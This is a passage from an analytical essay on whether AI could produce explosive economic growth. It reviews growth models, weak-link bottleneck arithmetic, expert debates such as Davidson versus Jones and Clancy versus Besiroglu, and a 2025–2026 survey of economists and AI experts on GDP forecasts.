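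With α at one third, the sum today is at most about 0.65, well below 1, which is consistent with a century in which growth did not accelerate. Full automation would raise α to 1 and the sum to 1.32. The sum reaches 1 when α is 0.68, so explosive growth does not strictly require machines to do everything. In the simplest case, α equals the share of tasks that are automated. Where tasks substitute poorly for each other, bottlenecks mean that a much larger share must be automated.

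The calculation therefore already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Growth would accelerate after full automation unless research became so unproductive that the 0.32 fell almost to zero, or something else reduced α to well below 1.

This assumes that money can buy every part of research. Korinek and Suh also treat research as a set of tasks, but only the automated tasks contribute to the feedback. If AI could do half of research, the 0.32 would fall to 0.16, so α would have to exceed 0.84. Their 18 percent figure doesn't include any feedback from ideas.

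### How long acceleration takes

An economy can meet the condition for accelerating growth and still take decades to reach growth of 30 percent a year. One example is the fully automated economy in which output starts at a third of capital, with the same saving and depreciation as before. If ideas are growing by 1 percent a year when automation is complete, the ratio is 0.32, and doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas, growth starts at 4.3 percent. It passes 10 percent after about 32 years and reaches 30 percent after about 54.

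If output equals capital at the start, growth begins at 21 percent and reaches 30 percent in about nine years. So over the next decade or two, the cost of machine workers matters much more than idea feedback. Explosive growth soon after full automation requires either cheap machine workers or research that responds much more strongly than Bloom's data suggest.

### Is the result built into the assumptions?

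The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published its essay as a critique of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu. It calls their result a trivial consequence of setting α to 1. This is a fair objection without idea feedback, because growth then fades if α is even slightly below 1. With idea feedback, the result holds for α as low as 0.68. The essay acknowledges this but predicts that the 0.32 margin will shrink towards zero as AI researchers multiply, which would make the result depend again on α being almost exactly 1.

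The essay also describes a pizzeria that puts its revenue into making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people have enough pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't help much in making them. If new products keep absorbing research, individual firms can have increasing returns while the economy as a whole does not.

Davidson examined a formal model of this kind by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms appear at just the rate needed to keep growth steady. He objected that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. The model still made him slightly more confident that growth could stay steady.

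Steady growth needs special assumptions too. In many of the models that economists use to explain the past century, growth stays steady only if one parameter has an exact value. Otherwise it fades or explodes. The version Davidson finds most convincing attributes steady growth to an exponentially growing research workforce, but the workforce will not keep growing that way if population growth slows as the United Nations expects. So theory does not support treating growth of 2 percent a year for ever as a neutral default.

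### The economists and researchers who built the case

Economists developed much of this theory themselves. In 2001 Robin Hanson added machines that could do most jobs to a standard growth model. The model's growth rate rose from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he took to be about 40 percent.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones followed in 2017 with a model that treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu's published debate from June 2023, includes a simple version. In this version, inventing something requires completing every one of many tasks. Each task takes 1 percent more work every year because ideas are getting harder to find. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel,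 and growth stays at 2 percent, much as it did in the twentieth century.

In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth temporarily. Aghion and Charles Jones helped build this model and have published modest growth estimates elsewhere. Those estimates are consistent with the model because they do not assume that machines do every task.

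In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to rule out a dramatic effect from AI this century. His argument draws on history as well as equations. For thousands of years, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world output rose from about 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent over several thousand years, and then to 3 percent within a few hundred. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and soon afterwards growth stopped accelerating. If output could instead produce more AI workers, the feedback loop would start again.

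Davidson's best evidence for the loop, apart from the long-run trend, is a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that were isolated from each other for millennia. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions are a very small sample, and the ancient growth figures are highly uncertain. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another.

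Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. His central estimate was about 25 percent, though it was unstable, and he thought stagnation was more likely, at about 40 percent. The 25 percent reflects his doubts in 2021 about whether human-level AI would arrive in time. Assuming human-level AI, his estimate was more than one in three, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who now expects such AI soon.

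### Benjamin Jones's review

Davidson asked several economists to comment on drafts, including Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 model. Jones praised the report's clarity and balance but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He had few objections to the equations, but he doubted that their assumptions would hold in practice.

Jones first questioned the historical argument. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and might do so again. But the multiple depends on how slow ancient growth was, and if that growth was close to zero, the multiple is almost infinite. Jones thought it safer to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of nearly 30 points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. His reply shows that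 explosive growth is not absurd, but gives little reason to think it likely.

Jones also asked what such growth would consist of. At 30 percent a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. They would have to replace nearly all their equipment within a few years, over the objections of those who owned the old equipment or had trained to use it. More machines would not always help. Self-driving cars remove the driver, but putting more of them on the road doesn't get people across town faster, because that requires inventing a faster way to travel.

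Davidson suggested a route that needs fewer inventions. If everyone on earth could consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones replied that most countries are poor because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve them. He eventually accepted that 30 percent growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate.

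### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu went through nine objections to explosive growth and estimated how likely each one was to prevent it if AI could do most or all human work. They rated five, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, as "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent) and four as "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent). On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers got the technology out.

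Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, the chance that all of them fail would be only about 24 percent if they were independent and each had a probability of success in the middle of its range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because AI clever enough to get around one obstacle can probably get around others. They settle on "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent, and call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

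The argument about independence is sound, but the odds depend heavily on it. The individual ratings are also judgments, and several concern subjects that neither growth theory nor machine learning covers, such as how governments would respond to AI. The odds are best read as the opinion of two people who have thought carefully about the models.

### GATE

The 30 percent in Cunningham's table comes from GATE, the most detailed model of this kind. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announced the model and an online version that lets users change the assumptions. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes the model's three linked parts. In the first, investment buys computing power and research into better chips and algorithms. In the second, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks. In the third, AI workers, human workers and other capital produce output, part of which people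 reinvest in AI.

The model combines knowledge from both fields, and its builders consulted economists including Charles Jones, Tyler Cowen and Korinek. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Andrei Potlogea, an economist, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, were surprised that growth rose so early. They then added three factors to the model: uncertainty among investors, benefits from research that companies cannot capture, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. According to Epoch AI, growth with all three was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

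The default settings also give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". The same settings put the ideal investment in AI at $25 trillion for 2025 alone, while the Stargate project that OpenAI had announced was worth $500 billion. The figure is high because the model assumes a planner who foresees the full automation of work for which the world now pays roughly $50 trillion a year in wages. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but they acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out.

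The second explanation seems more likely. GATE assumes that software can replace people at any task without robots, and it leaves out the time firms need to adopt a technology. It also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which lowers its growth figures. But GATE calls for about fifty times as much investment as anyone is making, so it does not describe the present well, and this should reduce confidence in its dates.

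In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts", and recommends using the model to understand general patterns rather than to get precise figures. Potlogea and Ho conclude from it that nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### Can models reach so far beyond experience?

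Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the 2023 review, discussed this question in *The Great Inflection?* Both assumed AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do, and they defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy agreed that Besiroglu had described the growth models fairly but had doubts about using them here. Economists have to simplify, and they do so in ways that make little difference to whatever they are trying to explain. The further someone takes a model from the conditions it was built for, the more likely one of those simplifications is to matter. Ten years of 20 percent annual growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, and no economist has been able to test a model under such conditions.

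Besiroglu answered that growth has accelerated before, after the invention of farming and with industrialization, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10 percent a year. Clancy accepted these as reasons not to rule out explosive growth, but he pointed out that economists do not usually attribute any of those episodes to a sudden increase in intelligence.

They then turned to why a century of automation had not accelerated growth. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each took over a small part of production, required expensive changes around them, and had to be individually designed by engineers. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers could extend it by adding computing power. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow such a system down. Crops need time to grow, a robot may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human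 apprentice, many professions require a licence, and much clever work, such as advertising against a rival, adds little to total output. He doubted that any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they probably would.

Besiroglu replied that with enough resources people could work around many of the delays. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for each one to fail, and simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy found this speculative, and much of it was, as was much of his own list. No one can predict from growth theory or machine learning how quickly medical regulators will accept simulated trials.

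Clancy ended with a more general argument. If reasoning alone can predict an economy so unlike any in the past, a technology with vastly more reasoning ability could probably transform the world. Otherwise, AI may change the world less than its builders expect. This argument is neat but not very convincing, because an AI system could also run experiments and learn from the results, as people do.

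Clancy's warning about models is stronger, but it does not by itself favour low growth. A forecast of 2 percent growth for an economy in which machines can do all the work also applies past experience to conditions nobody has seen. Distrust of the models should widen the range of forecasts in both directions. Clancy's low odds come mainly from his list of bottlenecks. Besiroglu concludes that reasonable odds lie anywhere between 25 and 75 percent, and that range reflects the uncertainty better than his own estimate of 65 percent.

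### How much economics is behind the high figures

Researchers, including leading growth economists, have modelled how explosive growth could happen, and they state their assumptions openly enough for critics to attack them one by one. Many public statements forecasting explosive growth, including Amodei's and Douglas's, can fairly be described as having no economic modelling behind them, so someone who reads only the essays and interviews could easily conclude that none exists.

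But the literature supports a narrower claim than the one made in public statements. Most of the papers are about what would happen if AI could do nearly all human work, including physical work, and the odds they give are for this century. Davidson thought trends in economic data were a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years of 2021. An AI researcher who cites these models in support of 30 percent growth in the coming decade still has to show when machines will be able to do almost everything, how cheaply, and why people would invest enough to build them that fast.

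## Why bottlenecks can hold growth down

An economist can expect AI to become extremely capable and still forecast modest growth, as Charles Jones does. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he points out, as Conversable Economist reports, that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Most of what people buy also depends on many other things, which improved less than computing did.

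### Output from two groups of tasks

Suppose AI takes over one group of tasks, which produces *X*, while people and ordinary machines keep doing the rest, which produces *Z*. Economists usually combine the two like this:

$$Y = \left(a\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + b\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Total output is *Y*, the weights *a* and *b* reflect how important each group is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to:

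$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{X} + \frac{b}{Z}$$

The term *a*/*X* falls to zero if AI becomes infinitely productive at its tasks. If those tasks previously accounted for a share *s* of all costs, *a*/*X* was the same share of the right-hand side, so 1/*Y* falls to 1 − *s* times its old value and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−*s*).

The same arithmetic applies to a ten-hour journey with five hours in the air. If flying took no time, the journey would still take five hours, so it would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. AI researchers should find this part of the argument familiar.

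For any elasticity below one, the factor is:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table converts the results for an elasticity of one half into extra annual growth. The last column gives the factor for an elasticity of 0.3.

| Share made infinitely productive | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Extra growth over 10 years | Over 15 years | Over 20 years | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) |
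|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 1.35 |
| 67% | 3 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 1.60 |
| 90% | 10 | 25.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 2.7 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely good software would give a one-time gain in output of about 2 percent. Each increase in the infinitely productive share of the economy matters more when that share is already large. Going from 10 to 20 percent raises output by an eighth, while going from 80 to 90 percent doubles it.

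Choosing *s* in this economic argument requires a judgment about what AI will be able to do. With the same formula and an elasticity of one half, an economist who expects AI to master half of the economy's work will forecast 4.7 percent of extra growth a year over 15 years, while one who expects it to master nine tenths will forecast 16.6 percent.

Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that half of this pays for cognitive labour, meaning work a person could do remotely on a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, making that third of the economy infinitely productive raises GDP by about 19 percent. Conversable Economist gives the same 19 percent but describes cognitive labour as half of all inputs, which seems to be a slip because that share would give 35 percent.

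### How much the elasticity and the freed workers matter

The simple formula assumes that people whose work is automated do nothing useful afterwards. If they and all the other inputs to that work could move smoothly to the remaining tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). At an elasticity of 0.3, automating a third of the economy would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent.

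The truth is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant cannot become an electrician overnight. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, workers move between tasks without friction by default, and its builders acknowledge that this could make the estimated impact relatively aggressive. This assumption is one reason growth in their model takes off so early. AI researchers who assume that displaced workers will quickly relieve the next bottleneck are making a claim about how workers move between occupations, which labour economists have studied for decades.

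The elasticity matters just as much, but the evidence for it is indirect. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labour, which is related to, but not the same as, how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose estimates average 0.3, and newer studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. At an elasticity of 0.87, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would multiply output by about 15.

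Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are upper bounds, because when machines get cheaper, firms also hand over more tasks to them, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They also note that as computing got cheaper, computers' share of US business income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent. If tasks substituted easily for each other, businesses would have shifted towards whatever computers do well, and the share should have grown. This is decent evidence about computers but weaker evidence about AI, whose share of income could keep rising for a long time if it keeps taking over new tasks.

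### Jones and Tonetti's model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the benefits of automation come gradually, as machines keep improving at the tasks they have taken over from people. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

To estimate how fast machines took over tasks in the past, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. The tool listed tasks that each industry had always needed and estimated how far firms had automated each one by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

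Combining these estimates with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. In their data, people did only 19 percent of the tasks in 2023 but received 58 percent of the income, which shows how much the remaining tasks matter.

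The ChatGPT estimates are the weakest part of this calculation. If the true rate of automation is half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper's January version warned that its numbers were likely to change for this reason.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation also speeding up research. They run the model twice, with the same elasticity but different assumptions about machines:

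- If machines keep improving as they have in the private business sector, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

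Both runs use the same model of how tasks combine, so the difference between them comes from how fast machines improve. An AI researcher can therefore expect the faster run and still accept everything about bottlenecks. But the faster run has a problem, because its growth starts at 4.2 percent, well above the average US rate so far this decade.

The slower run also gives sceptics less support than it seems to. According to the paper's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the estimated past rate is 1.7 percent. Even in the slower run, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but so gradually that hardly anyone alive today would see it. Whether the last 3 percent of tasks can ever be automated makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

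The figures have changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, and in March they put it at 13 percent. By May, in the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the fast run was called "Moore's Law everywhere" and its growth reached 13 percent. The more important result is that the slow run has stayed slow in every version.

### Coey's criticism

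Dominic Coey thinks the paper is a very reasonable account of past growth, but doubts it will persuade AI optimists. He notes that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. He suggests five changes.

Coey first objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this objection. In its model, machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards those with little data and automation keeps advancing. But companies had the same incentives between 1950 and 2023, so Jones and Tonetti's historical rate already includes much of this effect. Coey's objection matters only if AI makes it easier than before to aim research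 at a bottleneck.

Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI in it cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. He doubts that research productivity will stay the same when AI helps scientists find earlier work and choose better experiments. Both objections depend on facts about AI that could not have appeared in growth data up to 2023.

He would extend the model with "digital workers", a kind of labour that companies can accumulate by investing in AI. This would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour, but only for tasks that digital workers can do, so a shortage of nurses or electricians would remain.

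His last suggestion may matter more in the near term. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never help people with the work they keep. In practice, people often use AI as a tool. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent better each year at the tasks they still do, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI helps an electrician diagnose faults in half the time, that rate could be much too low for a decade or two.

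Coey offers no numbers of his own and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Others have built some. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### AGI soon and half a point of growth

Bottlenecks can make a growth forecast much lower, but not arbitrarily low. Tom Cunningham argues that AGI arriving soon is hard to reconcile with only half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

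The weak-link formula gives one way to check this. Half a point a year for ten years adds up to about 5 percent. With an elasticity of one half, AI would produce that gain by becoming infinitely productive in 5 percent of the economy and useless in the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would be 11 percent. An AI that does roughly all cognitive work would cover about a third of the economy. For that AI to raise output by only 5 percent, the elasticity would have to be about 0.11, far below nearly all the estimates.

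A forecaster can still hold both views by assuming that AGI arrives late in the decade, that few firms use it at first, or that GDP misses much of the benefit. These assumptions are reasonable, but they make the low figure depend much more on timing, adoption or measurement than on bottlenecks. Someone who defends half a point by citing weak links alone is probably imagining something less capable than AGI.

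### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. An ordinary textbook model produces it with innocent-looking numbers. But Moll and Imas argue that five assumptions, usually unstated, would all have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
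- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They doubt that all of this will happen soon, and have bet money that it won't. They also stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is enormously uncertain and isn't a forecast.

This baseline already assumes a large effect from AI. Growth of 4.7 percent doubles GDP in 15 years. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would multiply it by 1.35 over that time, so AI has to supply another factor of about 1.5. In the table above, that takes infinite productivity in a third of the economy, or roughly all cognitive work. Growth of 10 percent for 15 years would require a factor of 3.1 from AI, which takes infinite productivity in 68 percent of the economy, about the share paid to all labour. The formula leaves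 out extra investment and better research, so the true requirements are lower, but double-digit growth probably needs machines that can do a lot of physical work.

AI researchers seem most likely to overlook the condition about spending, which is missing from Amodei's list of limits. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. As the share of spending on these rises, growth depends more on how fast they improve.

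In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that most studies examine how much more AI will let people produce, and few examine what people will want AI for. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Everything now depends on electricity, yet generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of UK GDP, and printing accounts for 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while more of the economy's value comes from trust and relationships between people.

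Her examples show convincingly that a technology can transform an economy and end up as a small part of it, but not that growth stays low in the meantime, because cheap electricity also made many other industries possible. People who saved money on candles spent it on things that other people made, but if AI can also make most of the new things people want, a shift in spending will create a bottleneck only if customers specifically want a human being. Economists can study how much extra people pay for handmade goods or human company, but nobody has observed that preference when the alternative is as good as future AI might be.

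The condition about buyers and investment is also mainly economic. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic paper that Jones co-wrote, labour receives only 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Many households would have less to spend, so the owners of capital would have to buy or invest much more. They might well do so, but that doesn't follow from AI's abilities alone.

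Weak links could also hold growth down by making cyberattacks more damaging. Jones points out that bottlenecks delay AI's benefits but may bring its harms forward, because breaking one link, such as the financial system, can damage the whole chain. But a steady level of damage would lower GDP without lowering its growth rate for long. To keep growth out of double digits year after year, the damage would have to keep increasing, and security researchers can judge better than economists whether it will.

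The condition about research is not strictly necessary. Korinek and Suh assume full automation and very high saving, and reach 18 percent growth without any improvement from automated research. Explosive research would make double-digit growth possible with less automation or saving.

Listing conditions that must all hold can also make the outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions are not independent. AI that can automate work across the economy could probably automate much of research too. The nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu considered are not independent either.

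### How long technologies take to spread

How quickly AI spreads determines which column of the growth table applies. If AI eventually doubles output, the extra growth is 7.2 percent a year if the doubling takes 10 years, but only 1.7 percent if it takes 40, about as long as electricity took to spread.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data years or decades later, once businesses had adapted. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He also cites the delay in self-driving cars, now more than 20 years after driverless cars raced across the desert in 2005. Unlike with electricity, much of that delay came from making the technology reliable, and only some from persuading people to use it.

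Some computer scientists also expect slow change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He generally views AI as a normal technology, but he made an exception for some future discontinuity, for example if AI starts to improve itself.

The usual reply is that AI will spread faster because it needs less from its users. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors, but a firm can get a better AI model over its existing internet connection. Patel imagines a system that learns a company's business by reading its messages. Such a system could also remove many of the causes of past delays, whereas electricity never helped owners redesign their factories.

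This reply is strong for office work, and economists who simply apply electricity's 40-year delay to AI are guessing about how AI will behave. The reply is weaker where the delay comes from licences, legal liability, construction or training people, which AI researchers often overlook. A system that does all its own integration work still has to wait for a hospital board to approve it.

### Which tasks stay slow

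Radiology shows what AI researchers can miss when they predict the future of a job from AI's ability to do one task. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Hinton was wrong partly because radiologists do much more than read scans, which someone who studies work could have told him. When a machine does part of a job faster, the person doing the rest can become more valuable.

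Economists are guessing when they say which tasks will stay slow. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will still be needed to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewire an old building, run a kindergarten class, negotiate a delicate deal or play professional sport. The list is plausible, but nothing in their growth data supports it, and economists' earlier lists of what machines could not do have proved unreliable.

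Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by an AI optimist who heard Jones speak, rejects the list. It predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because software is now general enough to learn physical work and the remaining problems with robots are mostly ordinary engineering. The post takes a big step in extrapolating from benchmarks of cognitive work to physical work, and its date is at least as speculative as Jones and Tonetti's.

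One forecaster who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 does not dispute that bottlenecks limit output. He thinks that after 2030 they will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. He also thinks Jones's own model would produce roughly his forecast if it used his dates for robots.

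## Surveys that separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about growth

Cunningham, who compiled the table of forecasts, concluded in 2025 that forecasts of growth differ mainly because people expect different things of AI: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed much less over how fast AI will spread or how easily its work can replace people's. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts on these questions and reached the opposite conclusion in March 2026.

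### The survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its authors come mostly from universities, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They report answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. For most results they combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour.

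Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
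- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were also warned that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

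Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast GDP growth without assuming any particular one. They then forecast growth under each scenario. These conditional forecasts show what growth economists and AI experts expect when both start from the same description of AI.

### What the groups expect

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent and AI experts put it at 62 percent, so the two groups hardly differ about how fast AI will improve.

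Their growth forecasts for the near future are also alike. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

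If economists forecast low growth mainly because they underrate AI, their forecasts should rise sharply when they assume rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s rises by one percentage point. That would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050, and Karger and colleagues point out that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001. But the increase is small for a scenario in which AI and robots surpass people at most kinds of work. The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts also widens, from 0.5 percentage points to 1.8, when both groups assume rapid progress.

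The two groups' other forecasts suggest why they disagree about growth. Under rapid progress, economists expect people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours by 2050, and AI experts expect 60 percent. Both groups expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 2.5 percent a year and similar shares of adults to be in the labour force. If they agree on all of these, the extra growth that AI experts forecast has to come mostly from more capital, as it does in models where machines replace workers and people keep building more machines. This evidence is only suggestive, because the AI experts' medians come from fewer than 50 people, some of whom may never have used TFP before.

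Economists attributed their modest forecasts mostly to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

The weak-link formula can be used to check whether the economists' answer is plausible. Their forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be about 40 percent higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, AI would produce that gain by becoming infinitely productive in 29 percent of the economy and useless in the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would be 55 percent. The rapid scenario describes AI that could do more than this as early as 2030, so the economists must expect severe bottlenecks,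 very slow adoption or both. Those views are defensible, but some respondents may not have fully accounted for the scenario. The survey showed them charts of past growth next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have moved their answers closer to the historical rate.

### Dividing up the disagreement

To find out what drives the differences, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. Imagine drawing a growth figure at random in three steps. First pick a scenario, then pick an economist, then pick one value from the range that economist thinks possible in that scenario. For growth in 2025–2029, the results vary for four reasons:

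- Each economist is unsure about growth even when the scenario is known (78.7 percent of the variance).
- Economists disagree with each other about growth in the same scenario (16.1 percent).
- Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen (4.9 percent).
- Economists disagree about how likely each scenario is (0.3 percent).

Only the 16.1 and 0.3 percent figures measure disagreement between people, and the first is more than 50 times the second. For 2045–2049, they are 19.4 and 0.3 percent. The pattern is similar among AI experts, at 14.3 and 0.5 percent for the earlier period and 31.1 and 0.4 percent for the later one. Karger and colleagues conclude that disagreement is mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

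Two further comparisons support this conclusion. Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the rest. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to another group of experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029.

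### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The 0.3 percent depends heavily on how much respondents think AI matters for growth. In this method, the share of the variance that comes from disagreement about AI is

$$\frac{\Delta^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(p)}{\text{total variance}}$$

where *p* is the chance an economist gives to rapid progress, and Δ is how much higher average expected growth is with rapid progress than without it. If AI made no difference to growth, Δ would be zero, and economists could disagree completely about AI without adding anything to the variance.

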